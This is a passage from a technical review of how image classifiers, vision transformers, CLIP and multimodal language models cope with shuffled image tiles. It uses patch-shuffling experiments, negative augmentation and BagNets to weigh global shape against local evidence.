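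Across the 43 networks, which include transformers and networks trained with text, accuracy on square tiles had a rank correlation of 0.56 with shape bias. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when an image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. If failure on shuffled tiles were a sign of relying on shape, this correlation should be negative. Accuracy on the tiles correlated more strongly (0.85) with accuracy under distortions such as noise and blur, so the test may partly measure how well a network tolerates unusual images in general.

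### Networks trained to favour edges or shape

*The Shape of Events* compared ordinary networks with networks that learned partly from event-camera data. An event camera records changes in brightness, so its output emphasises edges. The researchers used a network trained on such data as the teacher for a ResNet-34, which learned from ordinary photographs to match both the correct labels and the teacher's outputs.

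With a strong training recipe, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 75.9% on intact ImageNet images to 53.8% on images cut into 16 shuffled tiles, so it kept 71% of its original accuracy. The edge-trained network fell from 70.8% to 37.5%, keeping 53%. As the grid became finer, edge-trained versions of four other convolutional architectures, including VGG-16 and ConvNeXt, also lost accuracy faster than the ordinary versions.

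Greater use of shape would explain this, and other tests in the paper support that explanation. Under the original recipe, the edge-trained network beat the ordinary one on drawings (28.1% against 23.7%) and on photographs reduced to black and white (49.0% against 41.4%). The pixelation results, however, suggest that sensitivity to the seams also contributed. Pixelation replaces small blocks of an image with single colours, which adds false edges without moving anything. Under severe pixelation, the edge-trained network kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the ordinary one.

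Another ResNet-34 in the same paper was trained on a mixture of ordinary photographs and stylised ones, in which a program had replaced the original textures with those of paintings. This network's shape bias was 0.43, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary network. It also recognised the objects in 25.8% of thin edge maps, compared with 10.8% for the ordinary network. But its accuracy on shuffled and rotated tiles fell in much the same way as the ordinary network's.

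A network can therefore become better at using shape without becoming worse at using local content. The loss under shuffling measures only how well the network uses what remains, and in this case it did not show the network's improved use of shape.

Heinert and colleagues got a very different result with a ResNet-101 trained only on stylised images. It scored 87.5% on intact photographs but only 3.0% on 64 square tiles, compared with 66.4% for the standard version. This is probably because the network was never trained on the natural textures that survive inside a tile, whereas half of the training images in the 2026 study were ordinary photographs. Its score is also less than half of that expected from uniform guessing among 16 categories, which suggests that the shuffled images biased it towards particular wrong labels. The same network scored 30.9% with irregular cells, so 3.0% understates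 what it could recognise from local content.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

The effect of shuffling also depends on what the pictures show. In their second experiment, Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 15 datasets, five each of ordinary photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. They suppressed shape by shuffling patches, colour by converting images to grey, and texture by applying a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. They reported chance-corrected accuracy.

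| Images | Loss from shuffling | Loss from smoothing texture | Loss from removing colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Largest of the three losses | Very small | Small |
| Medical images | Smaller than for photographs | Moderate for tissue and blood cells, little for retinas and skin | Large, except for chest X-rays, which are already grey |
| Satellite and aerial images | Smaller than for photographs | Large in all five datasets | Considerable |

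These differences make sense given the tasks. Doctors use colour to judge skin lesions and stained tissue, and a field or a residential area seen from above is largely a repeating pattern with no fixed outline. Shuffling removes less evidence when a class has little global shape. A network's response to shuffled tiles therefore depends partly on the dataset, even when the architecture stays the same.

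Pretraining also affects how much shuffling hurts a network. In the main comparison, only the networks for ordinary photographs were pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining the satellite networks in the same way made shuffling hurt them by up to 7% more, and removing texture or colour hurt them by up to 20% less. But pretraining does not explain why shuffling hurts most on photographs, because networks trained on photographs from scratch relied on local shape even more.

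Networks trained from scratch lost more accuracy than pretrained ones when the tiles were large, but on several datasets they did better when the tiles were very small. This advantage was greatest on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, where the network kept fairly high accuracy even on fine grids. Colour and petal texture may be enough to distinguish many flowers.

The medical results are less certain than the others. On the retina images, the ResNet-50 reached a class-averaged accuracy of only 44.5% across five classes, against 20% for guessing. On the corrected scale, this 24.5-point gap becomes the full range from 0 to 1, so an error of two percentage points in the accuracy on altered images becomes an error of about 0.08.

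### Which classes resist shuffling

Burgert and colleagues also calculated relative accuracy for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The average was 0.24 with 36 shuffled tiles and 0.62 with the bilateral filter. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than the filter did in 88.0% of classes, and more than removing colour did in 94.2%.

The two alterations differ in strength, so these figures do not establish that 88% of classes depend more on local shape than on texture. By the study's measures, shuffling reduced the shape score to 0.18, but the filter left the texture score at 0.52. A stronger filter would have caused larger losses. This problem affects the comparison between kinds of image less, because each dataset received the same alterations.

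Corn also remained recognisable after shuffling, as did the zebra, guacamole and stone wall classes mentioned earlier. Their distinctive textures may not be the only reason, since a stone wall or a bowl of guacamole can fill most of the frame and leave few tiles of background. Bookstalls remained recognisable too, perhaps because a single tile can hold a row of book spines.

The list also includes Appenzeller, which Burgert and colleagues describe as a cheese. In ImageNet, Appenzeller is a breed of dog, so an explanation based on the texture of cheese would be wrong. The black, white and rust colouring of the dog's coat may still be visible inside the tiles. Its place on the list may also be due to chance, since each class has only 50 validation images. If a network classifies 37 of them correctly when they are intact, each correct answer on the shuffled images adds 2.7 percentage points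 to the relative accuracy. If the network often confuses the breed with similar dogs, it gets fewer intact images right, and each shuffled image changes the ratio more.

Some classes lost an unusual amount of accuracy when the images were turned grey, including ladles and coffeepots, which have no typical colour. The networks may have used colour to separate the object from its surroundings, or they may have done worse because the grey images were unlike those they were trained on. A drop in accuracy after removing a cue therefore does not show that the networks used that cue to identify the class.

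### Why low accuracy is harder to interpret

RegNetY recognised 96.3% of the images with 64 tiles in random order, which is fairly firm evidence that the content of 28-pixel tiles is enough for this network to tell the 16 categories apart. This conclusion applies only to that task, since distinguishing a dog from a car takes less evidence than distinguishing two breeds of dog. RegNetY can also use shape, since it scored 79.7% after a filter smoothed away texture and kept the main contours.

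Low accuracy on shuffled images has at least three possible causes. Shuffling the tiles destroys the original arrangement and adds unfamiliar seams, and the grid may also cut up small parts that the network relied on, such as a head or a wheel. Any of these could explain why VGG19 recognised only 21.8% of the images with square tiles.

The three causes can also occur together, and their effects can vary between images. A low average alone therefore cannot show how much of the loss comes from disrupted shape and how much from seams. Comparing the alterations in the table below can rule out some explanations, because each introduces a different combination of changes.

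| Alteration | Tiles in new positions | Parts cut up | False edges | Content turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seams copied onto the intact image | No | Slightly | Yes | No |
| Patch rotation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patch shuffle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In Burgert and colleagues' seam experiment, the results differed between two versions of ResNet-50. With 16 tiles, the version with modern training scored 0.87 with only the seams and 0.84 with the real shuffle, so moving the tiles lowered its score little more than the seams alone did. The version with basic training scored 0.81 with only the seams and 0.55 with the real shuffle, so most of the difference between its scores came from the moved tiles and cut parts.

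With 64 tiles, the two versions scored almost the same when the images had only the seams (0.55 and 0.54), but shuffling the tiles reduced the modern version's score to 0.34 and the other's to 0.07. The modern recipe must therefore have helped with something other than tolerating seams, even though its augmentation includes pasting rectangles from one image into another, which could have accustomed the network to straight seams.

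Comparing shuffled tiles with tiles rotated in place helps to isolate the effect of position. Burgert and colleagues found that rotation harmed classification less than shuffling did on images of blood cells and skin lesions, so those networks probably used the positions of the tiles. These images usually show one cell or lesion near the centre, and neither has an upright orientation. Rotating the tiles therefore leaves their content familiar and preserves the object's position.

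For most of the other datasets, rotation and shuffling gave similar results. In *The Shape of Events*, rotation lowered the ordinary network's score more than shuffling did: it scored 46.5% on 16 rotated tiles and 53.8% on 16 shuffled ones. Much of the loss under rotation probably comes from sideways and upside-down content, so similar results on the two tests do not prove that both losses come from disrupting global shape.

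Varying the grid size helps because large tiles leave most small parts whole. If a part *w* pixels wide and high is equally likely to be anywhere in a 224 × 224-pixel image, and the image is cut into *g* tiles per side, the probability that no cut crosses the part is ((224 − *gw*)/(224 − *w*))², or zero if *gw* is greater than 224. For a part 30 pixels wide, this is 71% with a 2 × 2 grid, 29% with a 4 × 4 grid and zero with an 8 × 8 grid. The total length of the seams rises from 448 pixels to 1,344 and then 3,136.

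A drop in accuracy that already appears with 4 tiles is therefore better evidence that a network uses global shape than a drop that appears only with 64. The results for adversarial training are fairly good evidence by this standard, because the adversarially trained network scored 12 points lower on 4 tiles than the underfitted network with similar accuracy on intact images.

A curve that falls steeply between 16 and 64 tiles is much less informative, because the arrangement simultaneously becomes more disordered, more parts are cut and the seams grow longer. Even after allowing for the seams, patch shuffle cannot fully separate the effect of losing the arrangement from the effect of damaging the parts. The visual anagrams made by Doshi and colleagues avoid much of this problem, because both animals are made of the same tiles.

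## Vision transformers and models trained with text, tested on shuffled patches

The seams between shuffled tiles account for part of a convolutional network's lost accuracy. A vision transformer can avoid much of this problem if the tiles coincide with its patches, because no patch then contains a seam.

### Why self-attention ignores order

A self-attention layer computes three vectors from the vector of each patch *i*: a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. It uses the same weights for every patch. It then calculates how much patch *j* should contribute to patch *i*:

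*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₗ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₗ/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The update for patch *i* is the weighted sum Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ.

Both sums run over all the patches, so the order of the patches does not affect them. If the patches are reordered, each one gets the same update as before, at a different place in the list. The remaining operations in a layer process each patch separately, so the same is true of the whole layer and of any stack of layers.

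The network predicts the label from an extra vector, the class token, that doesn't correspond to any patch. The class token's update is also a weighted sum over the patches. If a patch showing an eye has weight 0.8 and a patch of sky has weight 0.2, the result is 0.8*v*(eye) + 0.2*v*(sky), whichever patch comes first. Without position embeddings, the class token and the label are therefore the same for every patch order.

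With position embeddings, the input at place *i* is *p*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ, the content of the patch plus the embedding of the place. Suppose a shuffle swaps the first two patches, so that the network receives *p*₂ + *e*₁ and *p*₁ + *e*₂. Swapping the embeddings instead gives *p*₁ + *e*₂ and *p*₂ + *e*₁. These are the same two vectors in another order, and the order does not affect the class token. Any shuffle is a series of swaps, so shuffling whole patches has the same effect on the class token as shuffling the position embeddings. Shuffling larger tiles made of several whole patches is equivalent to moving the embeddings in blocks.

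Shuffling tiles that cut across the patches is a different test, because it also changes what the patches contain. With 24-pixel tiles and 16-pixel patches, every second seam runs through the middle of a patch, and five patches in nine contain pieces of more than one tile. In many of the other patches, the content is shifted by eight pixels. A fall in accuracy may then come from the damaged patches as well as from the lost spatial arrangement.

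### The first tests, in 2021

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) shuffled the patches of ImageNet photographs and found that DeiT, a family of vision transformers trained with heavy augmentation, kept more of its accuracy than convolutional networks did. The paper plots these scores as curves but doesn't give the exact numbers.

The curves for transformers with 196 patches peak at a 14 × 14 grid, where the tiles coincide with the patches. Each tile in a slightly coarser grid holds more of the picture, so the peak must come from the alignment.

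Naseer and colleagues also trained a transformer without position embeddings. It still classified intact images reasonably well, and shuffling affected it less than it did the standard version. Part of this result follows necessarily from the algebra above. With 16-pixel patches, grids of 2 × 2, 7 × 7 and 14 × 14 keep every patch whole, so they cannot change this network's answers. Only grids that cut through patches can lower its accuracy. Its accuracy on intact images is more informative, since the network never had any record of the patches' layout.

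"Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers" concluded that position embeddings contribute little to the structural information that transformers use. Another experiment in the paper, which blacked out a random half of the patches, suggests why. DeiT-S, with 22 million weights, still reached 70% accuracy, while a ResNet-50 of similar size fell to 0.1%. So a transformer can often find enough evidence in a fraction of the patches. The ResNet-50 scored so low partly because the black squares add strong false edges.

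In the other experiment, they shrank each picture to 128 pixels and placed it in one corner of a black 224-pixel square. DeiT-B scored between 69.2% and 69.4% in all four corners, compared with 81.7% on the original images. Position made almost no difference, so the loss probably comes from the smaller size and the black surroundings. ResNet-50 averaged about 5%.

Self-attention allows a transformer to ignore how patches are arranged, but the training images determine whether it does. When Naseer and colleagues trained transformers on stylised images, shuffling lowered their accuracy at least as much as it did for a ResNet-50 trained the same way. The stylised images, like those used to train the ResNet-101 described earlier, lacked natural textures.

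### Shuffled, rotated and infilled images

Qin and colleagues tested transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million photographs, and then trained further on standard ImageNet. One of them, ViT-B/16, which divides images into 16-pixel patches, labelled 84.1% of the intact images correctly. With shuffled 32-pixel tiles it scored 57.8%, about 69% of its original accuracy. An image 384 pixels wide, the size used in the last stage of training, divides into 144 of these tiles.

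With 24-pixel tiles, which cut across the patches, accuracy fell to 32.9%. A comparable convolutional network scored 9.2%. Qin and colleagues inferred that the transformer's confidence on shuffled images comes partly from using non-overlapping patches. However, a 24-pixel tile also has 56% as many pixels as a 32-pixel one, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of alignment. The peak at 14 × 14 in the earlier experiment is better evidence for that effect.

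Accuracy also stayed far above the chance level of 0.1% when the patches were rotated in place, and under a third alteration, infilling, which replaces the patches in the middle of the picture with patches from near its border. For example, it can overwrite the central 144 of 576 patches. The object is usually in the middle, so correct answers must come from the background or from parts of the object that extend beyond the centre. The surrounding patches stay in place, so a high score on infilled images is not evidence that the network ignores layout.

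The ViT-B/16 trained only on shuffled images scored about 5 points lower than a normally trained one on ImageNet and about 17 points lower on ImageNet-R, the largest gaps for any tile size tested. These gaps are about 6% of the normal network's accuracy on ImageNet and nearly half of its accuracy on ImageNet-R.

### Penalising confident answers on destroyed images

Qin and colleagues then tried to make transformers rely less on the cues that survive these alterations. Their method, negative augmentation, adds altered images to the training set as examples that the network should not recognise. Ordinary augmentation does the opposite, since it alters an image slightly and keeps its label. The training algorithm minimises

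*L* = *L*(labels) + *λL*(altered)

The first term measures errors on normal images, and *λ*, usually 1.5, sets the weight of the second. In the simplest version, the second term for an altered image *x̃* is

*L*(altered) = −(1/*K*) Σₖ log *p*ₖ(*x̃*)

where *p*ₖ is the probability that the network assigns to class *k*. With 1,000 classes, this term is smallest, about 6.9, when every class has a probability of 0.1%. If the network puts 90% on one class and divides the rest evenly, the term rises to 9.2. The training therefore pushes the network towards having no opinion about shuffled images.

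A second version trains the network to produce outputs that are far apart for an image and its altered copy, using the loss −‖*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x̃*)‖ averaged over the images. A third uses contrastive learning, which pulls the internal vectors of images from the same class together and pushes those of other images away. This version includes the altered copies among the images to be pushed away.

The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-B/16. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that many classifiers label incorrectly, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

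| Training | Altered images | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 77.6 | 6.7 | 50.8 | 20.3 |
| Basic | Rotated, first version | 78.2 | 7.0 | 52.4 | 21.4 |
| Strong augmentation | None | 79.1 | 7.2 | 55.2 | 23.0 |
| Strong augmentation | Shuffled, first version | 79.3 | 7.7 | 56.2 | 23.4 |
| Strong augmentation, ImageNet-21k | None | 84.4 | 28.7 | 67.2 | 38.7 |
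| Strong augmentation, ImageNet-21k | Shuffled, second version | 84.5 | 29.7 | 68.0 | 39.6 |

Most gains on the harder test sets are between 0.3 and 1.6 points, larger than the variation between repeated runs that Qin and colleagues measured for the strongest network. Accuracy rose in nearly all their comparisons. One exception is the second version with shuffled tiles and strong augmentation, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 0.4 points. The altered copies double the number of images in each training step, but batch size does not explain the gains, because doubling the batch without the copies reduced accuracy.

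The gains are still small next to the 17-point gap on ImageNet-R. After the new training, accuracy on altered images fell almost to chance, but the share of cue-conflict images that one such network classified by texture fell only from 71.7% to 66.5%. The network may have learned to detect altered images, for example from mismatched neighbouring patches, and to give no confident answer to them. It could then score near chance on shuffled images while still relying on the same local cues, rather than global shape, in intact photographs.

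### Whether the surviving features are "non-robust"

Qin and colleagues call the surviving features useful but non-robust, and say they do not indicate the class to a human. Their evidence is that the network trained only on shuffled images has a much wider gap on drawings and cartoons than on photographs.

That result has another explanation. A network trained only on shuffled images has had no chance to learn outlines that span several tiles, and drawings often keep the outline but leave out the natural texture. The wide gap on ImageNet-R therefore shows that global shape helps with drawings, but the local features may just be insufficient by themselves rather than misleading.

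The claim about people is also weak, because Qin and colleagues assumed that human accuracy on shuffled images is close to random guessing, without testing anyone. In the last stage of training, their method divides 384-pixel images into 64-pixel tiles, 36 per image, and shuffles them. Burgert and colleagues' participants kept 76.3% of their normal accuracy with 36 tiles, although they had only 16 categories to choose from. The method may therefore teach the network to give no answer to pictures that people can often recognise.

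A 64-pixel tile can hold parts of the object, such as a dog's eye and muzzle or a bird's beak, which remain good evidence in most photographs and many drawings. It can also hold a watermark or a patch of typical background, and "non-robust" is a fair description of those. Shuffling preserves both kinds of feature, so "local features" would be a more accurate name than "non-robust" for what survives.

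### Models that match images with captions

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learns from images and their captions instead of class labels. One network converts the image into a vector and another converts the text. Training makes the vectors similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for other pairs. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class and picks the closest match. It needs no training on that set of classes.

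Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, tested CLIP on 2,000 pictures of everyday objects from Caltech101. Its accuracy fell from 89.7% on intact images to 78.6% with shuffled 64-pixel tiles, 61.4% with 32-pixel tiles and 33.9% with 16-pixel tiles. Guessing among the 102 labels would give about 1%.

This version of CLIP uses 14-pixel patches, which don't line up with any of these grids. With 16-pixel tiles, the seams cut through 240 of the 256 patches. Part of the loss therefore comes from damaged patches, and tiles of 14 or 28 pixels would have isolated the effect of layout better.

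Lee and colleagues also adapted CLIP to recognise eight districts and cities in Greater Los Angeles from street photographs, which raised its accuracy from 39% to between 76% and 82%. Shuffling 16-pixel tiles changed 43% to 46% of the adapted models' answers, compared with 12% of the original CLIP's. The researchers interpret this increase as greater sensitivity to the arrangement of the scene. However, the original CLIP's 12% is hard to interpret, because a model that gives many images the same label can change few answers while recognising very little. Accuracy on the shuffled street scenes would be a better comparison.

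CLIP can also learn from shuffled images. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) describes training networks on them to detect AI-generated pictures. The other networks did worse than on intact images or failed to learn, but CLIP still learned the task. The paper attributes this to CLIP's pretraining with language. CLIP was also trained on far more images than most classifiers, which could also explain the result.

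In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues used shuffled images to examine a retrieval benchmark, in which a model has to find the right caption for an image among all the captions in a collection, or the right image for a caption. They cut the images into four rows, four columns or nine tiles and shuffled the pieces. The table gives the percentage of images for which the top-ranked caption was correct.

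| Collection | Model | Intact | 4 rows | 4 columns | 9 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 5,000 images | CLIP | 50.3 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 28.4 |
| | BLIP | 81.4 | 69.2 | 70.5 | 59.4 |
| | X-VLM | 79.1 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 46.3 |
| | Flava | 45.4 | 30.5 | 32.5 | 18.2 |
| Flickr30k, 1,000 images | CLIP | 78.4 | 68.7 | 69.9 | 55.9 |
| | BLIP | 97.2 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 87.5 |
| | X-VLM | 96.7 | 90.5 | 92.1 | 85.5 |
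| | Flava | 70.7 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 40.4 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the losses as marginal for most models. That fits BLIP's result on Flickr30k, where it kept 90% of its score with nine shuffled tiles, but CLIP kept only 56% on COCO and Flava 40%. Still, guessing on COCO would succeed only about once in 5,000 attempts, so models can solve much of this benchmark without the layout. Shuffling columns hurt slightly less than shuffling rows in all eight comparisons, perhaps because it keeps the sky above the ground.

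They argue that retrieval gives models little reason to learn relations between objects. Few collections contain both an image of a horse eating grass and another image whose caption uses the same words in a different order. A model can therefore find the right caption from the objects alone, treating it as a bag of words. CLIP is trained on a retrieval task, so it can use the same shortcut during training.

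In a direct test of relations, models chose between two captions for an image, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing scores 50%. Averaged across relations, CLIP and BLIP each scored 59% and X-VLM scored 73%. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", with 7,741 cases each, all four models tested scored between 49% and 52%. These left-right results are much stronger evidence of a problem with layout than the shuffled retrieval scores, because the questions can't be answered without the layout.

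Training CLIP further with wrong captions made by swapping words, together with similar images, raised its average on relations from 59% to 81%, but its score on left and right stayed at 50%. A model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without using the image, because the sentence is implausible. "The cup is to the left of the plate" is as plausible as the reverse, so the model needs the image to choose between them. The training evidently improved the use of word order much more than the use of image layout.

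The description of CLIP as a bag of words may also be too broad. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that the description applies when CLIP compares an image with a text, but not within the image or text vectors. If so, the image vector may contain information about the arrangement that the comparison with the caption does not use.

### Shuffled tokens in multimodal language models

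A multimodal language model gives text answers to questions about images. Usually, a vision encoder, often taken from CLIP, converts the image into vectors called visual tokens, which a language model processes together with the question. Researchers can shuffle either the image before it reaches the encoder or the tokens that come out. The results mean different things because the encoder still processes the intact image when only the tokens are shuffled.

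Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, shuffled the tokens of LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 576 visual tokens per image. Accuracy, in percent, hardly changed:

| Benchmark | Typical question | Normal order | Shuffled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | General questions about a photograph | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| POPE | Whether an object is present | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| GQA | Objects, attributes and relations | 61.4 | 58.6 |
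| CV-Bench 2D | Counting and spatial relations | 56.6 | 56.3 |

They concluded that the model treats an image largely as a bag of tokens. But the encoder had already processed the intact image, using its own position embeddings and attention between all patches, so each token can carry information about its patch's position and surroundings. The experiment shows that the language model needs little information from token order, but it does not show how much the whole system uses layout.

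Later work supports this distinction. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced information about the order of objects back to the vision encoder. In Qwen3-VL, some of this information enters through the early layers of the language model, which receive features directly from the encoder. Shuffling only the input tokens would leave this route intact.

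The effect of shuffling also depends on the questions asked. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) points out that shuffling LLaVA-1.5's tokens lowers accuracy on a synthetic benchmark where position is the only clue. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025) likewise reports better results on tasks about three-dimensional scenes with the standard patch order than with random orders.

Qi and colleagues also averaged the 576 tokens into fewer and fewer tokens, retraining the model each time. With a single token, accuracy on the standard benchmarks fell by at most 8.5%. They acknowledge that the drop may be small partly because many of the benchmark questions don't require spatial detail.

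They attribute the weak effect of token order to vector length. Visual tokens were typically 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens, which they argue drowns out positional information. Shrinking visual tokens to the length of text tokens raised accuracy on their own test of coloured shapes from 56.6% to 59.3%. Adding features from the encoder's middle layers raised it to 64.8%. The second change helped more, and it works by supplying better spatial information from the encoder, so vector length is at most part of the explanation.

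Shuffling also cannot lower a score that does not depend on the image. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) tested for this by replacing each picture with plain grey. Three recent models, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, still answered 64% to 90% of questions about parts and wholes correctly. On spatial questions, the real image raised accuracy by only 5 to 10 points. If a benchmark has many questions that can be answered without the image, a model can keep nearly all its accuracy on shuffled images while using neither their content nor their layout.

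A benchmark score that barely drops when the images are shuffled therefore has to be compared with the score on blank images. If both are about the same as the score on intact images, the model is answering from the text. If the shuffled score is close to the intact one and the blank score is much lower, the local content of the picture is enough for that model. But the benchmark may still contain questions about layout that the model gets wrong whether or not the images are shuffled, as CLIP does with left and right. The best evidence that a benchmark does not test layout therefore comes from a model that scores well on the intact images.

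Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, compared grey, shuffled and real images, shuffling the patches of pixels before the encoder processed them. Instead of accuracy, they measured the loss on the text that accompanies each image, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the correct words. The drop in loss from the grey image to the shuffled one measures what the model gains from the unordered patches. They call this "global information", although it excludes global shape. The further drop from the shuffled image to the real one measures what the model gains from the layout.

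For scanned documents, most of the image's benefit came from its layout. In a model with a pretrained encoder, the real image lowered the loss by 0.82 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), of which 0.70 came from layout. That 0.70 reduction roughly doubles the probability of each correct piece of text, on a geometric average. The image also raised accuracy on digits in the answers from 62% to 90%. Without a pretrained encoder, the same language model gained only 0.06 nats from layout and 2 to 3 percentage points on the digits.

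When the images were shuffled, the losses with and without the encoder differed by at most 0.04 nats on five of the six kinds of image. The encoder's advantage therefore came almost entirely from layout information, which a benchmark based on shuffled images would have missed. Some of what was measured as layout information may be a reaction to unfamiliar seams between patches, but seams alone would not explain the improvement in reading digits.

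Current public models also use layout when the task requires it. On the same documents, Ge and colleagues measured 0.65 to 0.82 nats of layout information in recent models with encoders, and 0.53 to 0.76 in models without them, such as Gemma 4 12B. On photographs with captions, the small models without encoders that they trained themselves gained more from the content of the patches than from their arrangement. Unordered patches lowered the loss on captions by 0.34 to 0.62 nats, and the arrangement lowered it by a further 0.21 to 0.27. Much of a typical caption names objects that are recognisable from a few patches, whereas a number in a document depends on the order of its digits.

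## Networks built to ignore spatial layout

Shuffling the input gives only indirect evidence about a network trained on intact pictures, partly because the shuffle adds false edges. Another approach is to keep the pictures intact and restrict the network so that it cannot use spatial layout beyond a small patch. The network's accuracy then measures how well ordinary photographs can be classified from local evidence alone.

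### Counting visual words

A simple program can often identify the topic of a document by counting words. Its vocabulary leaves out common words such as "the" and may treat "gigantic" and "enormous" as one entry. If "goal" and "referee" occur often, the document is probably about football, whatever order the words come in. Researchers call the resulting list of counts a bag of words.

Bag-of-features models apply this idea to images. They describe many small regions of a picture numerically and group similar descriptions into clusters, which serve as visual words. One cluster might correspond to striped fur and another to the rim of a wheel. A classifier then predicts the label from how many times each visual word occurs.

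According to Brendel and Bethge, these models and their extensions were the most successful approach to large-scale object recognition before deep learning. They reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the right label was among the model's five highest-scoring classes for up to 75% of images. Random guessing would give 0.5%.

### How a BagNet reaches its answer

Brendel and Bethge's BagNet (2019) is a ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters in place of most of the 3 × 3 filters. A 1 × 1 filter processes each position separately, so it does not widen the receptive field. The final features at each position therefore depend on a patch of *q* × *q* pixels, where *q* is 9, 17 or 33. Even the largest patch covers only about 2% of a 224 × 224 image.

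The network converts each patch *xᵢ* into a vector *f*(*xᵢ*) of 2,048 numbers. From this vector it calculates the patch's evidence for every class *c*, using the same weights *w*_c and constant *b*_c for all patches:

*e*_c(*xᵢ*) = *w*_c · *f*(*xᵢ*) + *b*_c

The score for the class is the average over all *N* patches:

*S*_c = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *e*_c(*xᵢ*)

The class with the highest score becomes the label. A sum is the same in any order, so rearranging the patch evidence cannot change the scores. In this invented example, a picture has four patches and the network chooses between two classes:

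| Patch | Evidence for flamingo | Evidence for stork |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 5 | 4 |
| Pink feathers | 4 | −1 |
| Long legs | 2 | 3 |
| Water | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

The network answers "flamingo", and it would give the same answer if the beak were below the legs and the water above them.

The important difference between a BagNet and an ordinary ResNet-50 is how much of the image each feature can depend on. Both average their features over all positions near the end, so the averaging alone does not remove layout. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the nominal receptive field of a ResNet-50 as 427 pixels, wider than the whole image. Its effective field is smaller, with a standard deviation of 62 to 65 pixels, but still much wider than a BagNet's patch.

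A BagNet's answer does not depend on the order of its patch evidence, but shuffling the tiles of a photograph can still change the answer. The patches overlap, so many of them cross the seams between tiles, and shuffling changes what those patches contain. When a 224-pixel image is cut into 16 tiles, only about a quarter of the 33-pixel patches lie entirely inside one tile, compared with 59% of the 17-pixel patches.

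BagNets' decisions come close to counting patches, although the networks do not sort patches into visual words. In one test, Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch's evidence for a class with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the average for that class depended only on how many patches passed. For some thresholds, BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy stayed within 3% to 4% of its normal value.

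### Accuracy on ImageNet

BagNets reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy with 17-pixel patches and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. The table compares them with ordinary convolutional networks, whose scores come from PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*. BagNets' top-1 scores, which count only the highest-scoring label, come from Doshi and colleagues.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
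| BagNet-17 | 55.1% | 80.5% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 79.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 87.6% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 92.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 94.0% |

BagNet-17 roughly matches AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard approach to image classification. BagNet-33 is 5 percentage points behind ResNet-50 on top-5 accuracy and 15 behind on top-1. Local evidence is evidently often sufficient to narrow the choice to a few classes, but less often to pick the right one. Even BagNet-9, whose patches are smaller than many eyes or wheels in the photographs, has a top-1 accuracy of 41.4%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

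The 15-point gap reflects more than the value of global shape, because a ResNet-50 can also use wheels, faces and patterns that are too large for a 33-pixel patch, even if it ignores how these parts are arranged.

Accuracy has risen considerably since 2019. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% top-1 accuracy for a vision transformer trained from scratch on ImageNet alone. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues tested EVA-02, a transformer also trained on larger collections, and its predictions matched 91.3% of the original labels. They left out images that show none of the 1,000 classes. They also found that about 12% of ImageNet's original validation labels are wrong, so small differences between the best networks mean little.

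BagNet-33's accuracy is now about 25 points below that of the best networks trained only on ImageNet, but part of that gap comes from better training. PyTorch lists 80.9% accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, nearly 5 points above the original. The published BagNets used PyTorch's older standard recipe, so the original ResNet-50 is the fairer comparison.

### Seeing which patches decide

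Because the score is a simple average over patches, researchers can see exactly how much each patch contributed. Brendel and Bethge used this to discover that BagNets often take a shortcut, recognising a tench by the fingers holding it.

The same maps explain many mistakes. BagNets identified book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, so they also treated lettering on T-shirts and websites as evidence for a book. The keys of a typewriter resembled those of a handheld computer. BagNets recognised grooms by the transition from suit to neck, which also appears in many other classes.

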